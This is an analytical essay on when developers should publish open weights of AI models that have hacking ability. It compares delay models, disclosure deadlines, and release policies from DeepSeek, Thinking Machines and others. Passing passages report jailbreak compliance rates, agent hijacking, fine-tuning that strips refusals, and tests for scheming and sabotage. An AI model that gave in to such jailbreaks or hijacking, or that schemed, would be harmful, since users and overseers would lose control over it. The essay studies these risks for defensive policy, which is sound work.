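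Distillation copies only what appears in the strong model's outputs. If the model refuses to write exploits, a rival can't collect them to train on, though general skill at coding and planning would still carry over. If distillation explains Kimi K3's relative weakness at hacking, filters on a hosted model protect against copying as well as direct misuse. That protection may not last long, since GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits about a month after K3's weights appeared, whether through distillation or Z.ai's own training.

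Giving access only to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, leaves rivals much less of the model's output to collect. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 still reached a similar level on one British test within about a month. OpenAI was probably already training the model when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Laboratories with similar methods and computing power tend to reach the same level at about the same time, whatever the limits on access.

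Theft would eliminate the lag for the thief, who would have the model itself. But a government that steals weights has good reason to keep them to itself. If it does, ordinary criminals gain nothing, but defenders may not know that their head start has ended.

Moonshot, Z.ai, Meta and Mistral released five large open models between them in the 100 days from July 27 to November 4, 2026. When releases are this frequent, a developer that isn't clearly ahead of the other three can keep very little from the public by being the only one to delay.

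### If several developers wait

The public gets a capability when the first developer publishes it. Suppose that five developers could publish models with the same dangerous skill in months 0, 1, 2, 4 and 7, and that those who agree to a delay each wait six months longer:

| Developers who wait | Month in which the public gets the skill |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| The first | 1 |
| The first two | 2 |
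| The first three | 4 |
| The first four | 6 |
| All five | 6 |

If only the first developer waits six months, public access is delayed by one month. If the first four all wait, the delay is the full six months, and the fifth need not join because it would not be ready to release a model before then. But if the third refuses, the public has the skill by month 2, even if the others wait. GPT-2's staged release had this problem in 2019, when several laboratories withheld comparable models but two students at Brown University released one.

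A joint delay is therefore much more valuable than a delay by one company, but much harder to sustain. A company that publishes while the others wait draws users and attention away from them, and it can argue that it does no harm because someone else would soon have published anyway. Mistral and Meta argue publicly for open weights, and Moonshot kept to its release date for K3 despite the findings of two governments.

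Governments could reduce the temptation by setting the same rule for everyone, but American rules so far focus on closed models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for hacking risk doesn't cover open ones. A national rule would also leave out developers abroad. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, so a joint delay without Chinese companies would resemble the row of the table in which only the first developer waits.

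A joint delay would also keep new open models from defenders for longer. Hugging Face's Clem Delangue points to his company's use of GLM-5.2 during the July break-in and argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls that overstated and thinks the industry should not publish dangerous capabilities, because a ransomware group can change its tactics within a week, which a hospital cannot do. Delangue's example is real, but Hugging Face needed a capable model without obstructive filters, which a closed developer could also have offered to a vetted company. If closed developers gave vetted defenders such access, a joint delay would harm those defenders less.

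Developers might find it easier to agree to leave out hacking skills than to delay release. Moonshot left cybersecurity data out of K3.1 Pro's training and still published on schedule. A company that does this loses little in the general market, so it has less reason to break the agreement. Open models would then fall further behind closed ones at hacking while keeping pace at everything else, until somebody restored the missing skills by fine-tuning.

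## A model of when a head start protects anyone

In 2026, closed periods often lasted only weeks and comparable open models arrived within months, while volunteer maintainers seemed likely to need years to fix the flaws Anthropic's models had found. Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* uses quantities like these in a mathematical model of who gains from a delay. The model includes a formula for the chance that defenders finish their repairs before attackers catch up. With plausible inputs, that chance is low for a closed period of a few weeks, and a longer period raises it only up to a limit.

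### Who is held back

Commey compares four policies for a model that could help both attackers and defenders. Under controlled access, the developer keeps the model on its own servers or behind an approval process. Under a defenders-first policy, selected defenders get the model at once, and the developer publishes the weights after a set time. Under the other two policies, the developer publishes the weights immediately, either with default safeguards such as trained refusals or with very few safeguards.

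The policies affect three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute while the model is closed, for example by stealing weights, distilling a hosted model, buying API access through an intermediary or using a rival's open model. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which argues for giving cyber defenders preferential access to AI, concedes that restrictions cannot fully close such routes. Opportunistic attackers have no substitute and act only if access is easy. Defenders are many independent maintainers and organisations, which often lack the money or connections to find a substitute.

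Withholding a model therefore delays only the people who have no other way to get its capability. Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers find a substitute after about 12 to 13 months on average and defenders after about 17. If the developer withholds the model for a year, a sophisticated attacker has a 61% chance of finding an equivalent in that time, and a defender has a 50% chance. Immediate release would raise both to 100%, an increase of 39 points for the attacker and 50 for the defender. When attackers find substitutes faster than defenders, they have the capability for longer than defenders do while the model is withheld.

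Commey does not conclude that developers should publish. Release adds nearly the full 100 points for opportunistic attackers, who would otherwise have had nothing, and it can't be undone. The comparison also reverses if defenders rather than attackers find substitutes quickly, or if the capability is much more useful for attack than for defence. The case for release is clearest when the main worry is a state that already has an equivalent model. Withholding then deprives defenders of a tool without reducing the state's abilities, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents enough harm by others.

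### The race between repairs and substitutes

For the defenders-first policy, Commey calculates the chance that defenders finish their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the weights are public. Defenders finish at a rate of μ per year, and attackers find a substitute at a rate of λ per year. A rate of 2.5 means an average wait of 1/2.5 of a year, just under five months. The closed period lasts τ years.

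The model treats both rates as constant, so someone who has not finished yet is as likely to finish next week as in any earlier week. The chance that defenders finish in a tiny interval dt around time t is then μe^(−μt) dt, and the chance that attackers still have nothing at that time is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two and adding up the results from the start of the closed period to its end gives

chance that protection comes first = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

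The first factor is the chance that defenders would win a race with no time limit. The second is the chance that at least one side has finished by the time the weights come out.

Commey's illustrative values are 2.5 for μ and 0.95 for λ. The value for λ implies that attackers need over a year on average, which looks too long, since UK AISI found that open models trailed closed ones at hacking by four to seven months. If attackers instead need four months on average, λ is 3. For an 11-day closed period like Kimi K3's, τ is 0.03, and the chance that either side has finished by the end is 15%. Defenders finish first in 45% of those cases, so the chance that protection comes first is about 7%. The chance is 13% for Mistral Large 4's 23 days and 43% for six months. It would not exceed 45% even if the developer never published the weights.

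The formula describes one repair by one organisation, but the result can also be read as the average share of repairs completed in time. This share depends heavily on how fast defenders are. Anthropic's figure of two weeks for a patch and Verizon's figure of 43 days for installing one add up to 57 days, so μ is 6.4. Volunteer maintainers would need almost four years to clear the queue at the rate they worked through Anthropic's reports between May and November. The average flaw would wait about two years, so μ would be 0.5.

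| Closed period | Repairs take 57 days (μ = 6.4) | Repairs take 4.8 months (μ = 2.5) | Repairs take 2 years (μ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 17% | 7% | 1% |
| 23 days | 30% | 13% | 3% |
| Six months | 67% | 43% | 12% |
| No end date | 68% | 45% | 14% |

All of these figures assume that λ is 3. For short closed periods, only the speed of repairs makes much difference. With Commey's slower attackers, the figure for 11 days and a μ of 2.5 is still 7%. Over six months or more, the attackers' speed matters as well, because it limits how high the figure can go, however long the closed period lasts.

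Commey gives a similar warning using a worse case, in which defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months. A one-year closed period would have an 11% chance of success, and extending it forever would add almost nothing. So a developer could truthfully announce a year's head start that protected about one system in nine.

Large technology companies are probably closer to the first column than to the last. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared companies that had early access to Claude Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian technology companies that did not. The companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the others, and still fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Outside researchers, who earn money by reporting flaws, shifted some effort to other companies' code, so some of the benefit may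 have spread.

Mosk also found that the share of flaws attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, while the number they exploited did not change. Defenders may have repaired the additional disclosed flaws before attackers could use them, or attackers may never have wanted to use them. The finding supports Commey's assumption that early access can lead to repairs, at least in companies with their own security staff.

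### What constant rates leave out

Assuming a constant repair rate simplifies the mathematics but is unrealistic, because repairs go through several steps. If a repair that averages 57 days is a single step with a constant rate, it has an 18% chance of finishing within 11 days, ignoring attackers. If it consists of a step averaging 14 days to write the patch and another averaging 43 days to install it, each with its own constant rate, the chance is 7%. The table therefore probably overstates how much the shortest closed periods help.

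For attackers, the assumption of a constant rate errs in the other direction. It gives them some chance of a substitute in the first week, although a new open model often takes months to appear. If the substitute arrived exactly four months into a six-month closed period, 57% of repairs with a μ of 2.5 would be in time, not 43%. All attackers could also download the same open model on the same day, which Commey's model rules out by treating the groups' searches as independent.

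The model also omits leaks by the selected defenders. They are easy to add, because Commey shows that the rates of separate routes to a substitute add up. If 50 partners held the weights and each had a 0.1% chance a month of leaking them, λ would rise from 3 to 3.6, and the six-month figure would fall from 43% to 39%. Commey also assumes that every repair works. On the other hand, the model understates protection at the end of the closed period because it omits defenders outside the selected group who find a substitute during that period.

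None of the rates has been measured. Commey lists six quantities that a real decision would need and that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated attackers take to get a substitute and how long defenders take to turn access into working protection. The published lag between open and closed models differs from the time attackers take to get a substitute, because an attacker may steal a model before an open one appears, or need months to put an open one to use.

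### Which policy comes out best

A defender who installs a repair a week after the weights come out has lost the race but is protected from then on. Commey therefore compares policies by adding up their benefits and harms over time. The harms include misuse by opportunistic attackers and a one-time penalty because a developer can't take weights back. The model discounts the future steeply, so harm two years away counts about half as much as harm today.

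Commey scored the policies with one main set of inputs, then ran the model with 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs and recorded how often each policy scored best. A further run used wider input ranges.

| Policy | Score with the main inputs | Share of combinations in which it is best | Share with wider ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders first, then public | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
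| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with few safeguards | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The shares depend on which inputs the analyst considers possible, and Commey warns against reading them as probabilities. With narrower input ranges, controlled access was best in only 7.7% of combinations. The defenders-first policy was best in 642 combinations, but its lead was less than 0.01 in 118 of them.

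The ranking depends strongly on inputs that have little to do with speed. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of combinations when opportunistic misuse was lowest and in 38.2% when it was highest. As the assumed benefits of openness rose, controlled access's share fell from 31.5% to 6.5%. Faster substitution by attackers had a smaller effect, reducing the share from 25.3% to 12.9%. Two people who agree about how fast rivals catch up can therefore still disagree about whether to publish, because one puts more value on privacy, competition and local control.

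With the main inputs, the model's best closed period is 1.72 years. Commey cautions against reading this as a recommendation, because the model capped the period at two years and the result is close to that cap. The head start explains little of that length, since at Commey's rates the chance that protection comes first rises only from 70% after one year to 72% after 1.72 years. The last months help in the model mainly by postponing opportunistic misuse and the losses from an irreversible release.

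The good results for open weights with safeguards depend on the main calculation's assumption that the default safeguards prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse indefinitely, which looks too optimistic. If, from the first day, every unskilled user downloaded a version stripped of its refusals, the safeguards would prevent nothing. Open weights with safeguards and the defenders-first policy, which ends in the same kind of release, would both score lower, and controlled access would score best on Commey's numbers. That is an extreme case, since some people will use whichever version they find first. But safeguards that hold for a few weeks are worth much less than Commey assumes.

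### Deadlines that make defenders faster

In Commey's formula, a longer closed period never reduces the chance of protection. Older research on the economics of software flaws gives a reason to doubt this. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public body that decides how long to keep a flaw secret and a software vendor that decides when to release the patch. Left alone, the vendor typically patches later than is best for society. The public body therefore does better by shortening the secret period, which pushes the vendor to patch sooner.

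The vendor's speed in that model depends on the deadline, while Commey's μ stays the same whatever the developer announces. The difference matters if selected defenders behave like vendors. With λ at 3, defenders working at a μ of 2.5 under a six-month deadline complete 43% of repairs in time. If an open-ended closed period let them slow down to 1.5, they would complete at most 33%, so the extra time would reduce protection.

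There is some evidence that deadlines work. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, which uses records from the CERT coordination centre and the security site SecurityFocus, found that disclosure speeds up patching. But a vendor that misses a deadline leaves its own product exposed, and its customers know whom to blame. An unpaid volunteer who maintains a small library, or a hospital with no spare staff, may be unable to work faster under any deadline. Arora, Telang and Xu also found that a longer period does not always produce a better patch, which removes one common argument for waiting.

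In one version of the model, some users can protect themselves without a patch, for example by switching off a vulnerable feature. These workarounds allow a shorter secret period, but they can sometimes raise the total cost to society, because users who have them impose costs on those who do not. A defenders-first policy may have a similar effect if attackers avoid the well-protected partners and concentrate on everyone else.

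### A game between developer, defenders and attackers

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the head start as a game. The developer moves first, committing to a number of weeks during which only defenders have the new model and attackers keep the previous one. Defenders and attackers then race over one, two or three flaws. Each week, each side attempts one step, with a chance of success that depends on which model it has.

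Defenders must find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, and users take another nine weeks to install it everywhere. Attackers need only find the flaw and write an exploit, or wait for the patch and work backwards from it. If both sides have Mythos Preview, the probabilities in the paper imply that attackers are ready after about seven weeks on average and defenders ship a patch after about ten. If attackers have only the older Claude Opus 4.6, they need almost twelve weeks, so defenders ship first.

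Landolt and colleagues conclude that defenders' protection comes from the gap between the two sides' models. Giving both sides better models raised the frequency of attacks in their game from 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Mythos Preview, and defenders ended up hardly better off. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best head start was 24 weeks, which reduced the frequency of attacks to 0.27.

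The case for some head start is stronger than the case for 168 days. The best length was 24 weeks with two flaws but 12 weeks with one, while Anthropic's models have found tens of thousands of possible flaws. The best length also depends on what each week of delay costs the developer. The researchers could not get that cost from public data, so they took a value from the range in which the best head start is neither zero nor the maximum. The probabilities came from five "experts", all of them OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with different instructions. When the researchers varied these probabilities at random, a head start was still best in 80% to 95% of trials for every step between models. This shows that the result holds under modest errors in the probabilities, but the experts may well share a large error because they are all the same model.

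The biggest difference from Commey's model is that attackers in the game can't get a comparable AI model from anyone else. They stay one generation behind until the developer publishes, and the researchers leave competition between laboratories to future work. If attackers take four months on average to find a substitute, the chance that they still lack one after 168 days is only 25%. In one British test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview after about a month.

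The two papers also disagree about the developer's interests. In the game, waiting costs the developer money, so it may choose a shorter head start than society would want. This fits a company that keeps a model from the public altogether, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Commey points out that a company selling hosted access profits from keeping its weights closed, so it may prefer to wait too long. This fits a company that opens a paid API first.

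In both models, attackers do not have access to the new AI model during the head start. This was roughly true of Mythos Preview but not of Kimi K3, which anyone could use through the API from the first day, with safeguards that did not stop it from developing attacks. Even the 7% is therefore probably too high for K3.

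## Rules proposed in 2026 for deciding when weights may be published

Commey's formula calculates how many repairs fit into a closed period of a given length. The rules that companies and think tanks proposed in 2026 mostly don't set a length. A developer following them publishes a model's weights once the model meets certain conditions, which could happen on the first day, after several months or never. The proposals differ over the conditions and who decides whether a model has met them.

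### Widening access as the evidence allows

In its July essay, Thinking Machines says a developer should establish that the model is safe and that the "ecosystem", the people and organisations that would have to cope with misuse, is ready for it. To judge the model, the developer tests what harmful tasks it can complete, how accessible it is, and what happens when someone removes the guardrails. The company describes readiness as layers of defence, including organisations that patch early or catch attacks in progress, and research on using AI models to strengthen defences at scale.

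Defenders need capable models to build these layers, but wider access lets in more people who might misuse them. Thinking Machines would therefore widen access in stages. It lists monitored API access, hosted fine-tuning and vetting of defenders as options, without fixing their order. At each step the developer would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. If a model doesn't qualify for publication, the developer would keep it at a more closed stage and could reconsider it later, because better defences may have made it less dangerous.

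Waiting can therefore help, but the company also warns that AI is advancing so fast that the stages must move quickly for what defenders learn to stay relevant. Open models trail closed ones at hacking by roughly four to seven months, so if a developer spent three months on each of three stages, attackers could probably download something comparable before the nine months were over. Defenders who got access only in the last stage would be preparing for a capability that attackers already had. Stages of two or three weeks would avoid this, but they would be better for learning how people misuse a model than for getting software fixed, because defenders would finish few repairs in that time.

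Thinking Machines didn't need the stages for its own first model, Inkling. It launched the model and released the full weights on July 15, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access* (2026). The essay appeared 16 days later. The company based its decision on Inkling's low marginal risk. Defenders already faced models that were just as capable, so their readiness mattered little.

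The company's own tests covered weapons and hacking, requests for harmful content, and misuse of the model's ability to work with tools, pictures and sound. Inkling scored about the same as other open models. Among the outside testers, FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking skills, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules, and Handshake AI examined how the model treats vulnerable users, including people at risk of self-harm.

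The findings from Scale AI and Handshake AI are useful to a company that wants to offer Inkling to customers. They are weaker evidence on whether to publish the weights, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model to behave differently. FAR.AI's work and the company's own fine-tuning study are stronger evidence for that decision.

On launch day, the company held back the weights of Inkling-Small, a model with 276 billion parameters, because it was still testing the model. It promised to release them "once that work is complete" but named no date (Willison, 2026, *Inkling*). The weights were out by July 31, at most 16 days later. Willison also noted that Inkling's model card, the document that describes a model and its tests, was much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories. Outsiders therefore had less information for checking the company's conclusion.

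Thinking Machines may decide differently about later models. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) notes that Murati, the company's founder, was at OpenAI when it withheld the full GPT-2, and that she may again decide case by case. OpenAI could not say in 2019 what finding would have stopped the last GPT-2 release. Similarly, Thinking Machines doesn't yet know how to measure readiness, so a developer could sincerely judge the same model ready or not ready.

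### Comparing a model with what people can already get

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, chose conditions that are easier to measure. On December 3, 2026 it published a 12-page summary of its policy on four "systemic" risks, which are cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. The company compares each new model with the strongest existing ones and assigns it to one of three levels. It does this separately for each kind of risk, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), so a model could be at L1 for biology and L2 for hacking. IT之家 gives these conditions:

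| Level | Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, testing without guardrails, and explicit approval; DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the global frontier | Red-line analysis that shows a sufficient safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally |

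A red line is the amount of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after DeepSeek adds protections. If DeepSeek cannot show a safety margin for an L3 model, it will not publish the weights.

According to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), permission to offer a model through the website or API does not include permission to publish its weights. DeepSeek could therefore run a model on its servers indefinitely while keeping the weights private. This is an important change for a company known for releasing its models openly, although DeepSeek hasn't named any model it will keep closed. It still says that open weights speed up research, encourage economic innovation, and help society defend itself.

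If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Removing the capability may appeal most to the company because it could still publish on time. But methods applied after training have mostly failed to remove capabilities permanently, so people would need to test the altered model again by trying to restore the capability. Thinking Machines also wants to separate dangerous skills from general intelligence, by selecting the training data or changing the model later, but treats this as an open research question.

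### What DeepSeek tests

DeepSeek tests every model it might publish without the protections that surround its hosted service, because these protections don't come with the weights (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). This is more realistic than testing the chatbot that the public uses. However, switching off a service's filters doesn't remove the refusals trained into the model, which can hide its abilities. OpenAI and Thinking Machines fine-tuned their models to comply with harmful requests before measuring the worst case. If DeepSeek does not do the same, it will underestimate what an attacker could get from the weights, and may assign a model to too low a level.

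DeepSeek also distinguishes between what a model can do and what it tends to do. It considers a model that can deceive people but shows no tendency to do so a different case from one that does deceive them. The distinction is sensible for a hosted model, whose behaviour only the developer can change. Once the weights are public, somebody can train the tendency into the model, so good behaviour in tests is a much weaker reason for publishing. Test behaviour is still relevant to accidents, because many people will use the model without altering it.

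The choice of test can matter as much as the way the model is prepared. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 trailed the leading American systems by about four months, which would probably make it L2 under DeepSeek's rules. If DeepSeek had used only CyberGym and treated the two closed models that GLM-5.3 reportedly beat there as the frontier, GLM-5.3 would have been at L3. Using more tests would reduce the problem, but someone would still have to decide how to weigh them.

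### DeepSeek judges its own models

DeepSeek decides which tests to use, which level a model belongs to and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal ethics committee of at least seven people must approve publishing any weights at L2 or above. According to 刘, the members come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee invites outside experts when it considers them necessary. Some voting members may therefore have built the model or be responsible for its commercial success.

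According to the policy, as quoted in Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, the red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that is still at an early stage. There is no agreed way to turn a test score into an amount of risk, so two careful committees could draw the line in different places. Because DeepSeek records the safety margin internally, outsiders may not be able to tell how close a published model came to the line.

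程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, reports that DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to assess the systemic risks of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, and that Concordia published the results on November 25. If the number in the model's name stands for August 13, the assessment came out more than three months after that version. An assessment published that late can help with planning the next model, but it can't inform the release of the one assessed. DeepSeek also promises a model card with every release of a general-purpose model, and technical reports where it considers them appropriate.

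Few of its competitors had published even that much. Actualno cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety test results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. By comparison, a written rule that could keep a company's best model off the internet is a step forward. But the company that wrote the rule can change it, and 刘 doubts whether developers will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

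### How a model can change level while it waits

DeepSeek's reported conditions include no minimum waiting time, but time still matters because the models used for comparison keep improving. For example, Moonshot's ExploitBench scores are 54.4 for GLM-5.3, 74.7 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 100 for the closed GPT-6 Astra.

If DeepSeek had finished a model in October that scored 70, and had used this test alone to judge hacking ability, the model would have been at L2 and needed the committee's approval, because GLM-5.3 was the best open model for which Moonshot gave a score at the time. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on November 4. DeepSeek's model would then have dropped to L1 for hacking, and DeepSeek could have published it after an ordinary assessment, even if the model was unchanged and nobody had repaired anything in the meantime.

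This is reasonable in terms of marginal risk, since attackers could already have downloaded a stronger model. But DeepSeek's standard falls whenever a less careful company publishes a stronger model. Özcan and colleagues made this objection to OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, calling the basis for its decision "a moving target". L1 contains only models weaker than an existing open one, so an L1 release can't raise the best publicly available ability. If every developer of open models followed DeepSeek's rule honestly, the public frontier would advance only through L2 and L3 releases, so most of the protection depends on how strict the committees are at those levels.

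The boundary between L2 and L3 also moves as closed laboratories advance. When they release a stronger model, an L3 model that DeepSeek has held back can become an L2 model, which needs approval but does not have to meet the L3 conditions. When they slow down, DeepSeek has more time to reach the frontier. According to 刘, Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards, and OpenAI had paused internal training. If such pauses became longer, more of DeepSeek's models would reach L3 and face its stricter conditions.

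The policy explicitly raises the possibility of a closed period at L2, where DeepSeek must consider a staged release but can decide against it. Kimi K3 would probably have belonged at this level in July. Under DeepSeek's rule, a committee would have had to approve the weights before Moonshot could release them at the end of its countdown, though the committee might have approved them on the same day.

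### Conditions based on threats

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposes another kind of condition in *Beyond the Binary*. Developers could share more capable models under the right conditions, and withhold or restrict them when there are credible threats of misuse. Like Thinking Machines, the think tank hopes to keep safe openness possible for later models, which may be more capable and harder to govern.

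Evidence of a credible threat is different from evidence of a dangerous capability. The British and American institutes showed that K3 could attack a weakly defended network, but they didn't identify a group that intended to use it that way. A developer that waited for evidence of intent might wait too long, since competent attackers may keep quiet about their plans. If it instead counted any dangerous capability as a credible threat, the condition would come close to DeepSeek's. Threats and capabilities are easiest to tell apart where a capability has existed for some time and investigators can see who uses it, as with ransomware.

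Supporters of open weights also have reasons to want restrictions. Özcan and colleagues value open models because startups, teachers and governments can use tools they otherwise couldn't, and because researchers can examine the models directly. They fear that the dangers will become clear only after a serious incident, which could turn the public against open models in general. On that view, delaying one dangerous release may protect the others. The argument is plausible, but the company that delays bears the burden alone, while all publishers of open models benefit from avoiding a scandal.

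### A schedule in return for antitrust protection

The opposite worry is that caution will leave American developers without good open models of their own. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October 2026 proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank in New York, starts from the popularity of Chinese models. They made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, models from Chinese laboratories handled more than 45% of the weekly volume by April 2026.

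The institute blames this partly on irregular American releases. A company that builds products on open models wants to know when the next one will come, but American laboratories publish weights voluntarily and on no regular schedule. Most of the leading laboratories don't open even their older models, partly because they fear distillation, which already happens to their closed models. According to the proposal, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3.

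The same laboratories have asked Congress for a *safe harbor*, an exemption from American antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. The exemption would let them work together against security threats such as theft and distillation. The institute would grant it on the condition that laboratories using it publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once those models had passed independent risk evaluations.

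A laboratory could choose whether to claim the exemption, but independent evaluators would decide whether its model was safe enough. Neither DeepSeek's committee nor Thinking Machines' tests provide for a decision by outsiders. A model that failed would stay closed. Because the commitment is to publish "versions" of the models, a laboratory could presumably meet it with a smaller model or one trained without the most dangerous material.

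A bargain of this kind has to specify what happens to a laboratory when its model fails an evaluation. If the laboratory lost its antitrust protection, it would have a reason to look for lenient evaluators. But if failure had no consequences, it could keep the protection for years while publishing little, and could even benefit from having dangerous models. Evaluators whom the laboratories neither choose nor pay would help with the first problem. A minimum number of releases would help with the second, but would put pressure on the evaluators to pass some models.

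This rule relies on timing more than the others do, mainly to benefit people who build on the models. A predictable release date would also let defenders know when to be ready, unlike the date Musk missed for Grok 3. But the models must first pass an independent evaluation, so the schedule is only as reliable as their chance of passing.

The exemption for cooperation on safety might also cover agreements to delay releasing weights. Several developers waiting together could keep a capability from the public for much longer than one developer acting alone, but an agreement between competitors to hold back products raises antitrust concerns. The institute's bargain, by contrast, is meant to get more weights published.

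### Strong enough to compete, safe enough to publish

The institute's conditions require an American open model to beat the Chinese alternatives, be safe enough to publish and not endanger the laboratories' intellectual property. The institute admits that this leaves only a narrow range of models, but argues that such models can exist.

Under DeepSeek's levels, a model that beats every open alternative at hacking is by definition at L2 or above for that risk. The reasoning behind the release of gpt-oss and Inkling, that people could already download something equally dangerous, would not apply to it. The conditions for release are easier to meet if a model leads in general usefulness but stays behind in the dangerous areas. Moonshot tried something similar by leaving cybersecurity data out of K3.1 Pro's additional training, and Actualno reports that Alibaba and Tencent have also released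 advanced models with reduced offensive hacking skills. But coding and hacking abilities overlap, so it will be hard to keep an open model behind in hacking if it sells well to programmers.

The institute argues in part that Chinese models are less secure for their users. In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American reference models. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were also 12 times as likely, on average, to be hijacked. OpenAI's gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as any DeepSeek model, so openness itself was not the cause.

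The hijacking results matter a lot to a bank that wants to run an agent on a downloaded model. The compliance figures are less informative about the risk of publishing weights, since an attacker who has the weights can remove an American model's refusals too. These findings are good reasons to want secure open models from American developers, but they have little bearing on how long after the API release the weights should be published. A laboratory could meet the need for secure models equally well by publishing on the first day or a year later.

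## Fixed dates compared with defence milestones

A developer that keeps weights closed temporarily needs a rule for when to release them. A *calendar trigger* is a fixed date or interval, such as 90 days after the API opens. A *capability-relative trigger* depends on how the model compares with those already available. For example, the developer might publish the weights once people can download an equally capable model. A *defence milestone* is a measurable level of protection that must be reached before release, such as patches on 90% of the systems at risk. DeepSeek's levels are a capability-relative trigger. The Manhattan Institute's predictable schedule is closest to a calendar trigger. Thinking Machines' idea of readiness is closest to a defence milestone, although the company can't yet measure it.

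| | Date | Comparison with other models | Defence milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone must measure | Days since hosted access began | Dangerous abilities of this model and of the best open ones, without their refusals | Protection in use at many organisations |
| Who can certify it | Anyone with a calendar | A testing laboratory | Someone with operators' data, or permission to test their systems |
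| Easiest way to game it | Publish an older or weaker version on the day | Choose favourable tests | Meet the measure without the protection |
| If a rival publishes first | Nothing changes until the date | The developer may publish | The weights stay closed, to less purpose |
| How the closed period ends | On the day | When a rival catches up | When defenders finish, if they do |

Few developers have written down such a rule. Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports of the ten most downloaded language model families of 2025 and found no mention of staged deployment, though some of the developers may still have practised it.

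### The case for a date

A fixed date is easy to check. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives each vendor a deadline for a fix and lists pending cases publicly on its *Reporting Transparency* page. One entry is a flaw in Apple's macOS that the team reported on October 30, 2026, with a deadline of January 28, 2027. On January 29, anyone can see whether the team kept to that deadline. A model developer could likewise announce the date closed deployment starts and the date it will release the weights.

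A date also commits the developer. Under a milestone, a company that earns money from hosted access can always decide that a rival's model isn't equal yet, or that defenders aren't ready. Once it has named a date, it has to break a public promise to delay further, as Musk apparently did with Grok 3. Defenders can also plan around a date. A hospital that needs to book an outside contractor can do so for March 1, but not for "when the ecosystem is ready".

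A fixed release date becomes a drawback if tests during the closed period go badly. Moonshot kept to its countdown despite what two governments' institutes had found about Kimi K3's hacking ability. A developer can also technically meet the date by publishing an unfinished version, as xAI did with Grok-1. A rule therefore has to specify which version must be released and which event starts the waiting period, since a preview for ten partners may come months before the public API.

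### Twelve years of 90-day deadlines

Software security has long experience with fixed deadlines. According to Project Zero (2019), its researchers had spent over a decade letting vendors decide when a flaw became public. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. The team then gave vendors 90 days, after which it published the technical details even if no fix existed. From February 2015, it could extend the deadline by 14 days if the vendor promised a fix within that time.

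| Outcome, February 2015 to July 2025 | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor fixed it within 90 days | 1,629 | 84.5% |
| Vendor fixed it in the 14 extra days | 238 | 12.4% |
| Project Zero published it without a fix | 60 | 3.1% |

The deadline is probably one reason vendors became faster at fixing vulnerabilities. One vendor's response became 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Schoen (2022) calculated that in 2021 vendors took 52 days on average to fix vulnerabilities reported by Project Zero, compared with about 80 days three years earlier. Schoen cautions that the samples are small and that vendors may handle Project Zero's reports faster than other reports because they know the team will publish.

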